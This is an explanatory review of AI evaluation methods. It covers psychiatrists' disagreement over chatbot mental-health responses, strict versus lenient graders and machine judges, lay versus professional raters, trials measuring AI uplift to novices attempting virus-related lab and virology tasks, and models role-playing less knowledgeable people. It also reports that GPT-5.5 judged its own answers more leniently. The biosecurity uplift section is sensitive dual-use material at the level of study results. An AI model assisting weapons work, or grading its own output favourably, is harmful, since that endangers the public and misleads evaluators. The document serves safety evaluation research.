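In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how much psychiatrists agree about AI responses to people with mental health problems. They wrote prompts about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, ADHD and other conditions, and collected 360 responses from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the rating scales, practising on examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated all the responses alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

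The table shows the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. The rest comes from the raters. Jafari and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as poor.

| Factor | One psychiatrist's ratings | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
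| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explains the AI's limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.8. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4.

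In interviews, C reported giving high marks only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. C thought this was essential because a chatbot cannot know how isolated a user is or whom they can turn to. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. A's first concern was whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and pointed out that a safe but cold reply may make someone close the chat. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances.

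Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from different professional frameworks and not from measurement error. The evidence for this is good on boundaries, where the psychiatrists' stated rules predict their scores. Even there, a better rating form could separate what a response contains from what it should contain. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a response mentions that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help, but still disagree about which of these a chatbot must do.

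The evidence for the other factors is thinner. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement came from individual raters' inconsistency. The psychiatrists also explained their ratings only after finishing them, and experts' explanations can be incomplete. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. For seven of the nine, the imitation was worse when the model was given the expert's background and stated criteria than when it was given the background alone. The model was small and may have used the criteria badly, but the experts may also not have known exactly how they scored.

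Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous subjects. The psychiatrists' ratings differed from their average by 0.60 points for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for those about ADHD. The difference between the two topics is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. It is also unclear who was strictest about harm, because the researchers describe 5 as the best score on every factor but interpret psychiatrist C's high scores on the two harm factors as signs of more harm. If 5 does mean best, C was the strictest about disclaimers and the most lenient about harm.

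### When clinicians agree

Clinicians can agree about safety when the questions are concrete. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six mental health clinicians reviewed 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians for each. Their form had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. The clinicians trained beforehand and got feedback after every 30 conversations. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, compared with the three psychiatrists' overall figure of 0.15.

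But all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, so they may share habits that other clinicians lack. Agreement about whether a chatbot did the things on a list also doesn't show that the list is right. Even with this form, the three clinicians disagreed on a quarter of the ratings. In their most common disagreement, one chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm".

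How much experts agree also depends on the question. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of a maternal health assistant, three medical professionals agreed moderately about whether answers were correct (a weighted kappa of 0.45) but barely about how well the assistant communicated (0.14). *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that clinicians agreed more about which of two responses was safer than about which they preferred overall.

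### How a strict or lenient grader changes a model's score

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether AI models detect when they lack the facts to answer a medical question. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 medical conversations. A good response would acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question, while an unsafe one would answer confidently as if nothing were missing.

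Two independent clinicians graded the same 50 responses and agreed on 74% of them. The strict clinician approved 52% and the lenient one 70%, while four machine judges approved between 66% and 84%. All four judges were clearly too lenient when measured against the strict clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was when measured against the lenient one.

The choice of machine judge also changed the models' ranking. The table shows how often each model gave an overconfident answer, first with GPT-5.5 as the only judge and then with judges from the three companies that had not made the model.

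| Model | GPT-5.5 as the only judge | Judges from the other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second safest when it graded itself and third when others graded it. The second column uses a different set of judges for each model, so its ranking is not perfectly fair. But Afrasyab got the same order with all four judges and with any one of them removed. The ranking was therefore fairly stable as long as GPT-5.5 was not the only judge.

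The study is small, and Afrasyab, a physician, both checked the shortened prompts and served as a third human grader. Of the 33 prompts behind the graded responses, 14 were still answerable after the deletion, and 7 asked for administrative work or rewriting. A confident answer to these may have been reasonable, so some of the disagreement may come from the test's design.

### How uncertain reference answers flatter a non-expert

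Disagreement between experts can also hide their advantage over non-experts. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, using a simple probability model. Suppose a test asks whether X-rays show a disease, and the reference answer to each question is whatever most experts chose. If 60% of experts give the majority answer to each question, a typical expert can expect to score only 60%, while someone who flips a coin can expect 50%.

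On a short test, that difference is easy to miss. The last column below assumes that the expert and the coin-flipper answer independently.

| Experts who give the majority answer | Expert's expected score | Coin-flipper's expected score | Chance that the coin-flipper ties or wins on ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 41% |
| 75% | 75% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 3% |

If an expert and a coin-flipper tie on ten disputed X-rays, an evaluator might conclude that the coin-flipper reads X-rays like an expert. Longer tests reduce luck's effect but do not raise the expert's expected score. An expert who agrees with the answer key 60% of the time has almost no chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100, while one who agrees 90% of the time almost certainly will. Noisy grading had a similar effect in the 2018 dispute over machine translation.

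Elangovan and colleagues found this pattern in 500 real chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the reference answers, and three others served as baseliners. The table shows how accurately the baseliners and Google's Gemini 3 recognised support devices.

| Reference radiologists who agreed | X-rays | Baseliners | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
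| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The model was 5 points behind on the most disputed X-rays but 26 points behind on the undisputed ones. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists scored 0.68 overall and Gemini 3 scored 0.66 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. On the 162 undisputed X-rays, the radiologists scored 0.70 and the model 0.35, but only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so the evidence for this large gap is weak.

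Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%. This is useful, but undisputed cases are often easy, and a system that matches experts on them may still fail on harder ones. The argument also applies only when the reference answer is an opinion. If a later biopsy shows who was right, a system can beat experts on cases that divided them.

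### Ways to combine conflicting verdicts

Suppose three clinicians review 100 answers. The lenient one approves 90, the middle one approves 70 of those, and the strict one approves 50 of those 70. Each common way of handling the disagreement leads to a different report.

| Method | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70% safe | The clinicians are equally reliable and make random mistakes |
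| Strictest grader | 50% safe | Approving a bad answer is much worse than rejecting a good one |
| Reporting the spread | 50% to 90% safe | Readers can use a range, and someone else will set the threshold |
| Discussion to consensus | Probably between 50% and 90% safe | There is a right answer, and good arguments count for more than seniority |
| Separate standards | 50%, 70% or 90% safe, depending on the use | Evaluators know which standard suits which users |

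In this example, the majority vote reproduces the middle clinician's opinion. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes that majority voting can drown out valid minority views. Jafari and colleagues object that averaging produces ratings that match no psychiatrist's actual judgement. A compromise can still be a sensible policy, but the people who adopt it should defend it as a compromise. When experts mostly agree on what they are looking for, the method of combining their judgements may hardly matter. In *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020), majority voting and consensus among pathologists produced counts of dividing cells that differed by only 0.22%. Weighting experts by past performance is another option, but it needs questions with known answers.

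Following the strictest grader suits cases where one bad answer could kill someone. But if any grader can veto an answer, adding graders makes the standard stricter. If each grader independently rejects 10% of good answers by mistake, three graders will reject 27% of them and ten will reject 65%. Rejecting answers can also do harm, for example if it teaches a chatbot to end a conversation with a lonely person at the first mention of distress. Afrasyab found that four machine judges agreed more with the strict clinician when all four had to approve an answer than under a more lenient rule, while their agreement with the lenient clinician barely changed. Strict rules therefore look more accurate if the evaluator has already decided that the strict clinician is right.

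Reporting the spread only puts off that decision, because a company still has to release the model or hold it back. The report is more useful if it also identifies which answers divided the experts. Jafari and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a human reviewer, or making the system more cautious about those subjects.

The psychiatrist study argues that discussion is unlikely to help, because it might require a psychiatrist to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. That could be right about boundaries, but the study did not test it. The psychiatrists discussed practice examples before they started and never tried to settle their final disagreements. Discussion may at least reveal that someone misread a response or overlooked a sentence.

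If a new person settles the dispute, the choice of that person matters too. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, either medical experts or fact checkers resolved disputed labels. The original annotators' precision (the share of the errors they flagged that counted as real) varied notably depending on which group resolved the disputes. One possible reason is that fact checkers rely on published sources, while medical experts also rely on clinical experience.

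Separate standards work best when a system has a known use. A crisis hotline can choose clinicians whose approach suits people in immediate danger. A general chatbot's developer doesn't know whether the next user will be in crisis or just curious, so it cannot choose one standard as confidently.

### Lay raters and professionals on questions of value

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the facts. Suppose that frequently reminding users that a chatbot is not a professional keeps some from relying on it too much but drives away others who have no other support. Psychiatrists may be able to estimate both effects, but their training does not settle how to weigh one group's interests against the other's.

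Members of the public have to live with these trade-offs, and they may also notice harms that a small professional team overlooks. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people in 30 groups, defined by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate AI-generated images for harm. If two groups rated alike, a person from one would have a 0.50 chance of giving a higher score than a person from the other. The chance was 0.55 for women compared with men, 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest.

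These average differences are small, but they can change the verdict on borderline images. The researchers simulated many five-person panels judging 450 images that might show bias. Panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 images, about 6% of the total, that panels of everyone else usually passed. The share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose images that had divided earlier raters.

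Professional raters trained in safety policy did not flag many of the images that lay raters flagged as biased. This supports the case for lay raters, but the researchers treated the lay verdict as correct. They also counted the higher of each lay rater's two scores, for harm to themselves and harm to others, which makes the lay panel look more sensitive. The researchers did not know the professionals' age, gender or ethnicity, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background.

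Demographic groups may matter less than these results suggest. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 lay people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%. Two people from the same group can therefore disagree widely, and a panel with the right demographic mix may still leave out important views.

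One argument for professionals is that they know more about consequences. In Li and colleagues' study, lay raters scored requests involving immediate dangers, such as crime or self-harm, higher than those involving psychological or social harm. A clinician may know that some psychological harm is serious but slow to appear.

Professionals might also be more consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and found that one rater scored two similar requests about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. When a rater scored two requests with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

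The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore partly select for strict ones. Neither the study nor Jafari and colleagues tested professionals in the same way, so these studies don't show that professionals are more consistent.

Lay raters may agree more about priorities than about thresholds. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, four raters ranked the categories of harm almost identically, but their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Each gave the highest ratings to harms close to their own experience of disability. A developer could use any rater's ranking to decide which harms to fix first, but its model's pass rate would depend on whose threshold it used.

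A representative panel may not protect the people most at risk. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of five will include none of its members 59% of the time, and when it includes only one, the other four can outvote that person. Developers should recruit extra raters from a minority when they want to find harms to that group, as Rastogi and colleagues did, and use a representative sample when they want to know what the public will accept.

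Evaluators can also divide the work between professionals and lay people. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026), a test of child safety, used a clinical psychologist to judge responses about mental illness, emotional dependence and the use of chatbots as therapists. For most of the other subjects, a panel of 30 parents judged whether responses were acceptable, without seeing a formal policy. When a second parent regraded responses to 30 prompts, the two agreed 78% of the time. The clinical verdicts had no such check because there was only one psychologist. The parents also judged on behalf of children, who may have a different idea of what helps them.

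Dividing the work by question might be better than dividing it by subject. In the dispute about disclaimers, any careful reader can count how many responses include a reminder that they come from an AI. Clinicians can study whether that reminder makes users more or less likely to seek help. Patients and the public can then judge which trade-off is acceptable, and the developer can publish the model's score under each standard they favour.

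## Novices as the reference person for dangerous capabilities

To judge how much a model could contribute to biological and chemical weapons, AI companies take a possible attacker as the reference person and measure uplift, the difference between what that person could do with the model and without it. A model that impresses a virologist may add little to what she can already do, while a weaker one might teach a beginner a great deal.

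### Who the safety frameworks have in mind

A safety framework is a company's public policy on which AI abilities call for stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one threshold for known weapons and another for new ones, which Anthropic (2026) revised in May to better match the threat it has in mind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical, which OpenAI was still applying to its models in 2026. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the definition of High for biology and chemistry.

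| Threshold | Person helped | What the model would make possible | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Obtaining and using a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist | Designing and using a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
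| OpenAI, High | "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | The tools available in 2021 |

OpenAI's "novice" may know more than the word suggests, since a biology graduate has a basic relevant background. Anthropic's well-funded team is far from a novice one. Its members might hold recent doctorates from leading universities and have millions of dollars to spend, but lack knowledge that only a few hundred people in the world have.

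Neither company says how many of these people a model would have to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Even 0.01% would be a thousand people if ten million have the right background.

The choice of reference person also affects the choice of protections. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft if a model could help people with basic training, and against well-resourced thieves if it could replace a top specialist. RAND's (2026) report on defences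 against AI-enabled biological attacks suggests that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone amateur, while a well-funded group is more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most early studies of uplift asked people to write plans or answer questions. The few done in a laboratory had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

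The 153 participants had at most two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological sciences, so they resembled the people described in Anthropic's first threshold. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters switched off. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They knew what they had to achieve but received no instructions or human help with the science. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

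Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks, which together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many people would complete all three. Active Site also published the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
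| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

In the bottom row, four people in the AI group finished, compared with five in the other group. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, so the result cannot show that AI was useless. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a drop of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

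The trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all five tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less persuasive than the planned comparison. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a modest one.

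The trial also doesn't show how many people could make a weapon. Participants had a laboratory, supplies and a ready-made list of goals, and the virus was simpler to produce than influenza. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and supplies, work out the goals and face harder tasks, but might have more than eight weeks and would not have to work alone.

### Novices who outscored experts on a screen

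AI made a much larger difference when the work took place entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and did the programming tasks, usually one each.

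Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate. This figure is a ratio of odds, where

odds = chance of a correct answer / chance of a wrong answer

AI helped novices get roughly 3.4 times as many answers right, raising their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, but they still got most answers wrong.

On four of the tests, Zhang and colleagues could also compare these novices with experts who had no AI. The novices with AI did better than the experts on three, including the first two below.

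| Test | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The experts could look things up but could not consult colleagues, and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. An expert with AI might have beaten both groups, so the result doesn't show that AI makes expertise worthless.

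Novices using AI often did worse than the AI models did alone. On LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biological research, the models scored 60.5% alone and novices using AI scored 42.2%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the virology test without human help. In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. A company that measures only novices with AI may therefore underestimate what a model can do for someone who uses it well.

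In one long virology task, AI gave no measurable benefit. Novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Everyone had received the scientific paper most relevant to the problem, so perhaps much of AI's benefit on the other tests came from finding the right information. But the organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so the evidence for this is weak.

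### Why the test scores did not carry over

Outscoring experts on a test with AI's help is different from doing better laboratory work with it. The test compares a novice who has AI with an expert who doesn't, while the trial compared novices with and without AI. An expert's score of 22% also doesn't measure how often she succeeds in the laboratory, where she can repeat an experiment, notice that something looks wrong, or ask a colleague. A novice who beats her score has matched only the expertise that the questions measure.

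Part of the task is also already done for a person answering a test question, because an expert has noticed a problem, decided which details matter and described them in technical language. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask a model or recognise when its answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues' data support this, since novices who used AI and said they were 100% sure were right only about 45% of the time.

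Some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image to analyse. But people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so lack of use is unlikely to explain the whole result.

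Wrong advice seems to have mattered too. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio to examine the AI group's conversations and notebooks. They looked at a planning decision for one of the core tasks, which participants could make entirely on a computer before any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having passed the first part of this decision, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. The new analysis found that only 29 people had followed a workable plan in their last attempt.

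| People counted as having a workable plan | Completed the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 56 (original analysis) | 12 | 21% |
| 29 (new analysis) | 12 | 41% |

Participants with workable plans may also have been more careful or capable than the others, so correct advice would not necessarily have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. Still, the reanalysis weakens the argument that practical skill is the main barrier and that AI therefore cannot help novices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with the leading models of late 2026.

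Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that working scientists also get less help from AI at the bench than elsewhere, which suggests that inexperience is only part of the problem. Newer tests try to come closer to ordinary laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced one with 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because tests that use polished figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Such a test can measure whether a model interprets messy evidence correctly, but not whether a novice would notice the evidence or act on the answer.

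### What virologists and forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares forecasts by virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table gives each group's median forecast for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

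| Group | People | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The results could have differed a good deal by chance. Five of the 76 unaided novices succeeded, so their underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. The superforecasters' forecast of 8% and the overall median forecast of 12% fall within that range, but the virologists' forecast of 30% does not. For novices with AI, the plausible range is about 2% to 13%, which is below even the superforecasters' forecast.

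The virologists' forecasts fit the curse of knowledge, since years of practice could make the work seem easier than it is. They differed most from the superforecasters on how well novices would do without AI. They differed less on the effect of AI, with the virologists' median rising by 10 percentage points when novices had AI and the superforecasters' by 8.

But the survey did not test this explanation. It included only 17 virologists, and the differences between their forecasts and those of the other respondents were not statistically significant, either for unaided novices (p = 0.18) or for novices with AI (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time, so the order could plausibly be due to chance.

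More strikingly, when Parry and colleagues ranked everyone on 12 questions with known answers, none of the top 15 forecasters was a virologist. If group membership made no difference, that would happen about 1.5% of the time. But they chose the cut-off of 15 somewhat arbitrarily, so that percentage may make the evidence look stronger than it is.

If virologists do forecast worse, the curse of knowledge may not be the reason. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities and may know that experiments often find smaller effects than people expect. Virologists may have pictured students they had taught, who could ask for help. The organisers also greatly overestimated how many unaided novices would finish the core tasks, planning for 19%, but underestimated how well novices would grow cells. A better test would have virologists predict novices' results on many tasks, and check whether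 each virologist overestimates novices most on the tasks she knows best.

The trial's result had a modest effect on respondents' estimates of the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents expected a completion rate of 7% if the trial were repeated with the AI models of 2026, and 11% with those of 2030. They made these forecasts before there was evidence that newer models avoid some of the earlier mistakes. Active Site plans to repeat the trial, but in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work.

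### Whether help to experts matters more

Critics of focusing on novices argue that a dangerous model will help specialists first, because specialists know what to ask and can spot bad advice. By the time a beginner can succeed with AI, a trained biologist may have been using similar models for years, so a company that waited for novices to succeed in a trial would get its warning late. Past attackers have also had more training than novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

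There is a little evidence that experts gain more than novices from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows. It describes an OpenAI study in which 50 people with doctorates and 50 students worked on planning tasks. With access to GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. These gains were not statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

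The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports the view that people who want to commit a biological attack rarely have the skills and resources for it. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who fears that AI will give "intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Amodei also worries that AI might let experts do even more damage.

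Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom 100,000 are experts, and one person in a million would attempt an attack.

| | Experts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of attackers | 0.1 | About 100 |
| Chance that each succeeds without AI | 10% | 0% |
| Chance that each succeeds with AI | 20% | 0.01% |
| Expected successes added by AI | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In this example, doubling an expert's chance of success adds no more risk than giving each novice a chance of one in 10,000. A trial with 153 people could not detect such a small chance. But the numbers depend on the assumptions that experts are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack, and that a novice's attack would do as much harm as an expert's. If experts were ten times as likely to try, or their attacks ten times as harmful, helping them would add ten times the risk.

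Nobody knows these numbers well enough to ignore either group. The frameworks partly reflect this, since Anthropic has a separate threshold for trained teams. Companies have also acted before a trial showed that their models were dangerous. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

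Trials with experts will be harder to run. Someone with three years of laboratory experience and someone with twenty may both count as experts, so a small trial could end up with unequal groups. To address this, researchers could have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Success is also harder to define when the task is to invent something new. A senior author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, argues that researchers should start piloting such studies now.

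The same author proposes running large trials about every six months, with quicker tests in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four spent more than a year preparing and running it. Developers released four leading models while the trial was under way, so they cannot wait for a trial of each model before putting safeguards in place.

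## Whether AI models can stand in for a less knowledgeable evaluator

An AI model playing a novice usually knows far more than the person it is supposed to represent. Evaluators may still want to use one because trials with real novices are slow and expensive, while a model can give thousands of answers cheaply. For example, an evaluator can ask a model to grade an explanation as a first-year student would, or to rate a product as a shopper who has never heard of it.

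### What the role requires

Some instructions change only the standard a model applies, so it can follow them without setting any knowledge aside. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, uses one prompt that describes a "highly critical academic reviewer", who should lower the score when in doubt, and another that describes a "supportive teacher", who should give partial credit.

Grading as a student is harder, because the model has to avoid using knowledge the student lacks and also make the student's mistakes. *PS²* (2026) defines the aim of simulating students as producing answers that closely match those of real students at the same level. Matching their total score is not enough. If beginners usually answer the first six questions of a ten-question test correctly and fail the last four, a model that fails the first four instead also scores six, but it would mislead a teacher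 about what to explain. Likewise, a model judging as a beginner should overlook the same errors a beginner would.

### How hard students find exam questions

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 4,183 questions from four exams, using questions whose difficulty was already known from real students' results. When estimating how hard each question was for students, the models saw its correct answer. The middle column below shows how well their estimates matched the students' order of difficulty, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The last column shows how many of the hardest third of questions for students were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models.

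| Exam | Average correlation with student difficulty | Hardest questions that nearly all models solved |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 32.2% |

The average correlation was 0.28, and stronger models were not reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44. The estimates clustered towards the easy end of the scale, as the curse of knowledge would predict. On the medical exam, nearly all models solved 75.6% of the questions, and the questions that students found hardest were barely harder than the rest for the models. Whether a model answered a question on that exam correctly was therefore a poor predictor of whether a student would.

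Telling the models to answer as weak students changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point in most cases. On the medical questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.9%, and GPT-4o's rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. Averaging a model's difficulty estimates across several student roles raised the average correlation to 0.35. Li and colleagues think this worked by cancelling out random errors, since any single role was as likely to hurt as to help.

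The study did not compare the models with human judges, who might not have done much better. The judges in Novaković's study of fitness examinations were also poor at this on one of their two tests. Li and colleagues also relied on instructions alone, without showing the models examples of students' mistakes or training them on students' answers.

Models gave much better results when they answered questions as simulated pupils than when they were asked how hard the questions were. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models answer each of 631 mathematics questions from a US national assessment many times, as pupils of different abilities. In each simulated class, 25% of pupils were below the basic level, 35% were at it, 25% were proficient and 15% were advanced. The share of simulated pupils who answered a question correctly correlated with real results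 at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

Models that were worse at mathematics tended to be better stand-ins for pupils. Gemma-2-9b, which could solve 72% of the questions, reached correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for Qwen2.5-32B, which could solve 93%. But a small Llama model that solved 81% reached only 0.42 to 0.44, so a weaker model must also fail on the questions that pupils fail.

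These correlations show that the method can sort questions by difficulty, but not that the simulated pupils score as low as real ones. An examiner would need to know that before using simulated pupils to set a pass mark.

### Personas told that they don't know something

Opinions have no correct answer, so it is harder to tell whether hidden knowledge has affected them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, solved this by inventing things nobody could know about. They paired 178 obscure but real supplements, chemicals, brands and other items with similar-looking made-up names, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. Five models from OpenAI and Google played people with little knowledge of the subject and rated both items in each pair from 1 to 7. The experiment collected 145,560 ratings, including some from expert personas and from models with no persona.

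In the main test, the researchers told each model that the person it was playing had never heard of the item. When they separately asked two of the models whether their personas knew the real items, each answered no to all 96 questions. Yet real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41), and the gap appeared in all five models. Asking a persona what it knows is therefore a poor way to check whether the model is staying in character.

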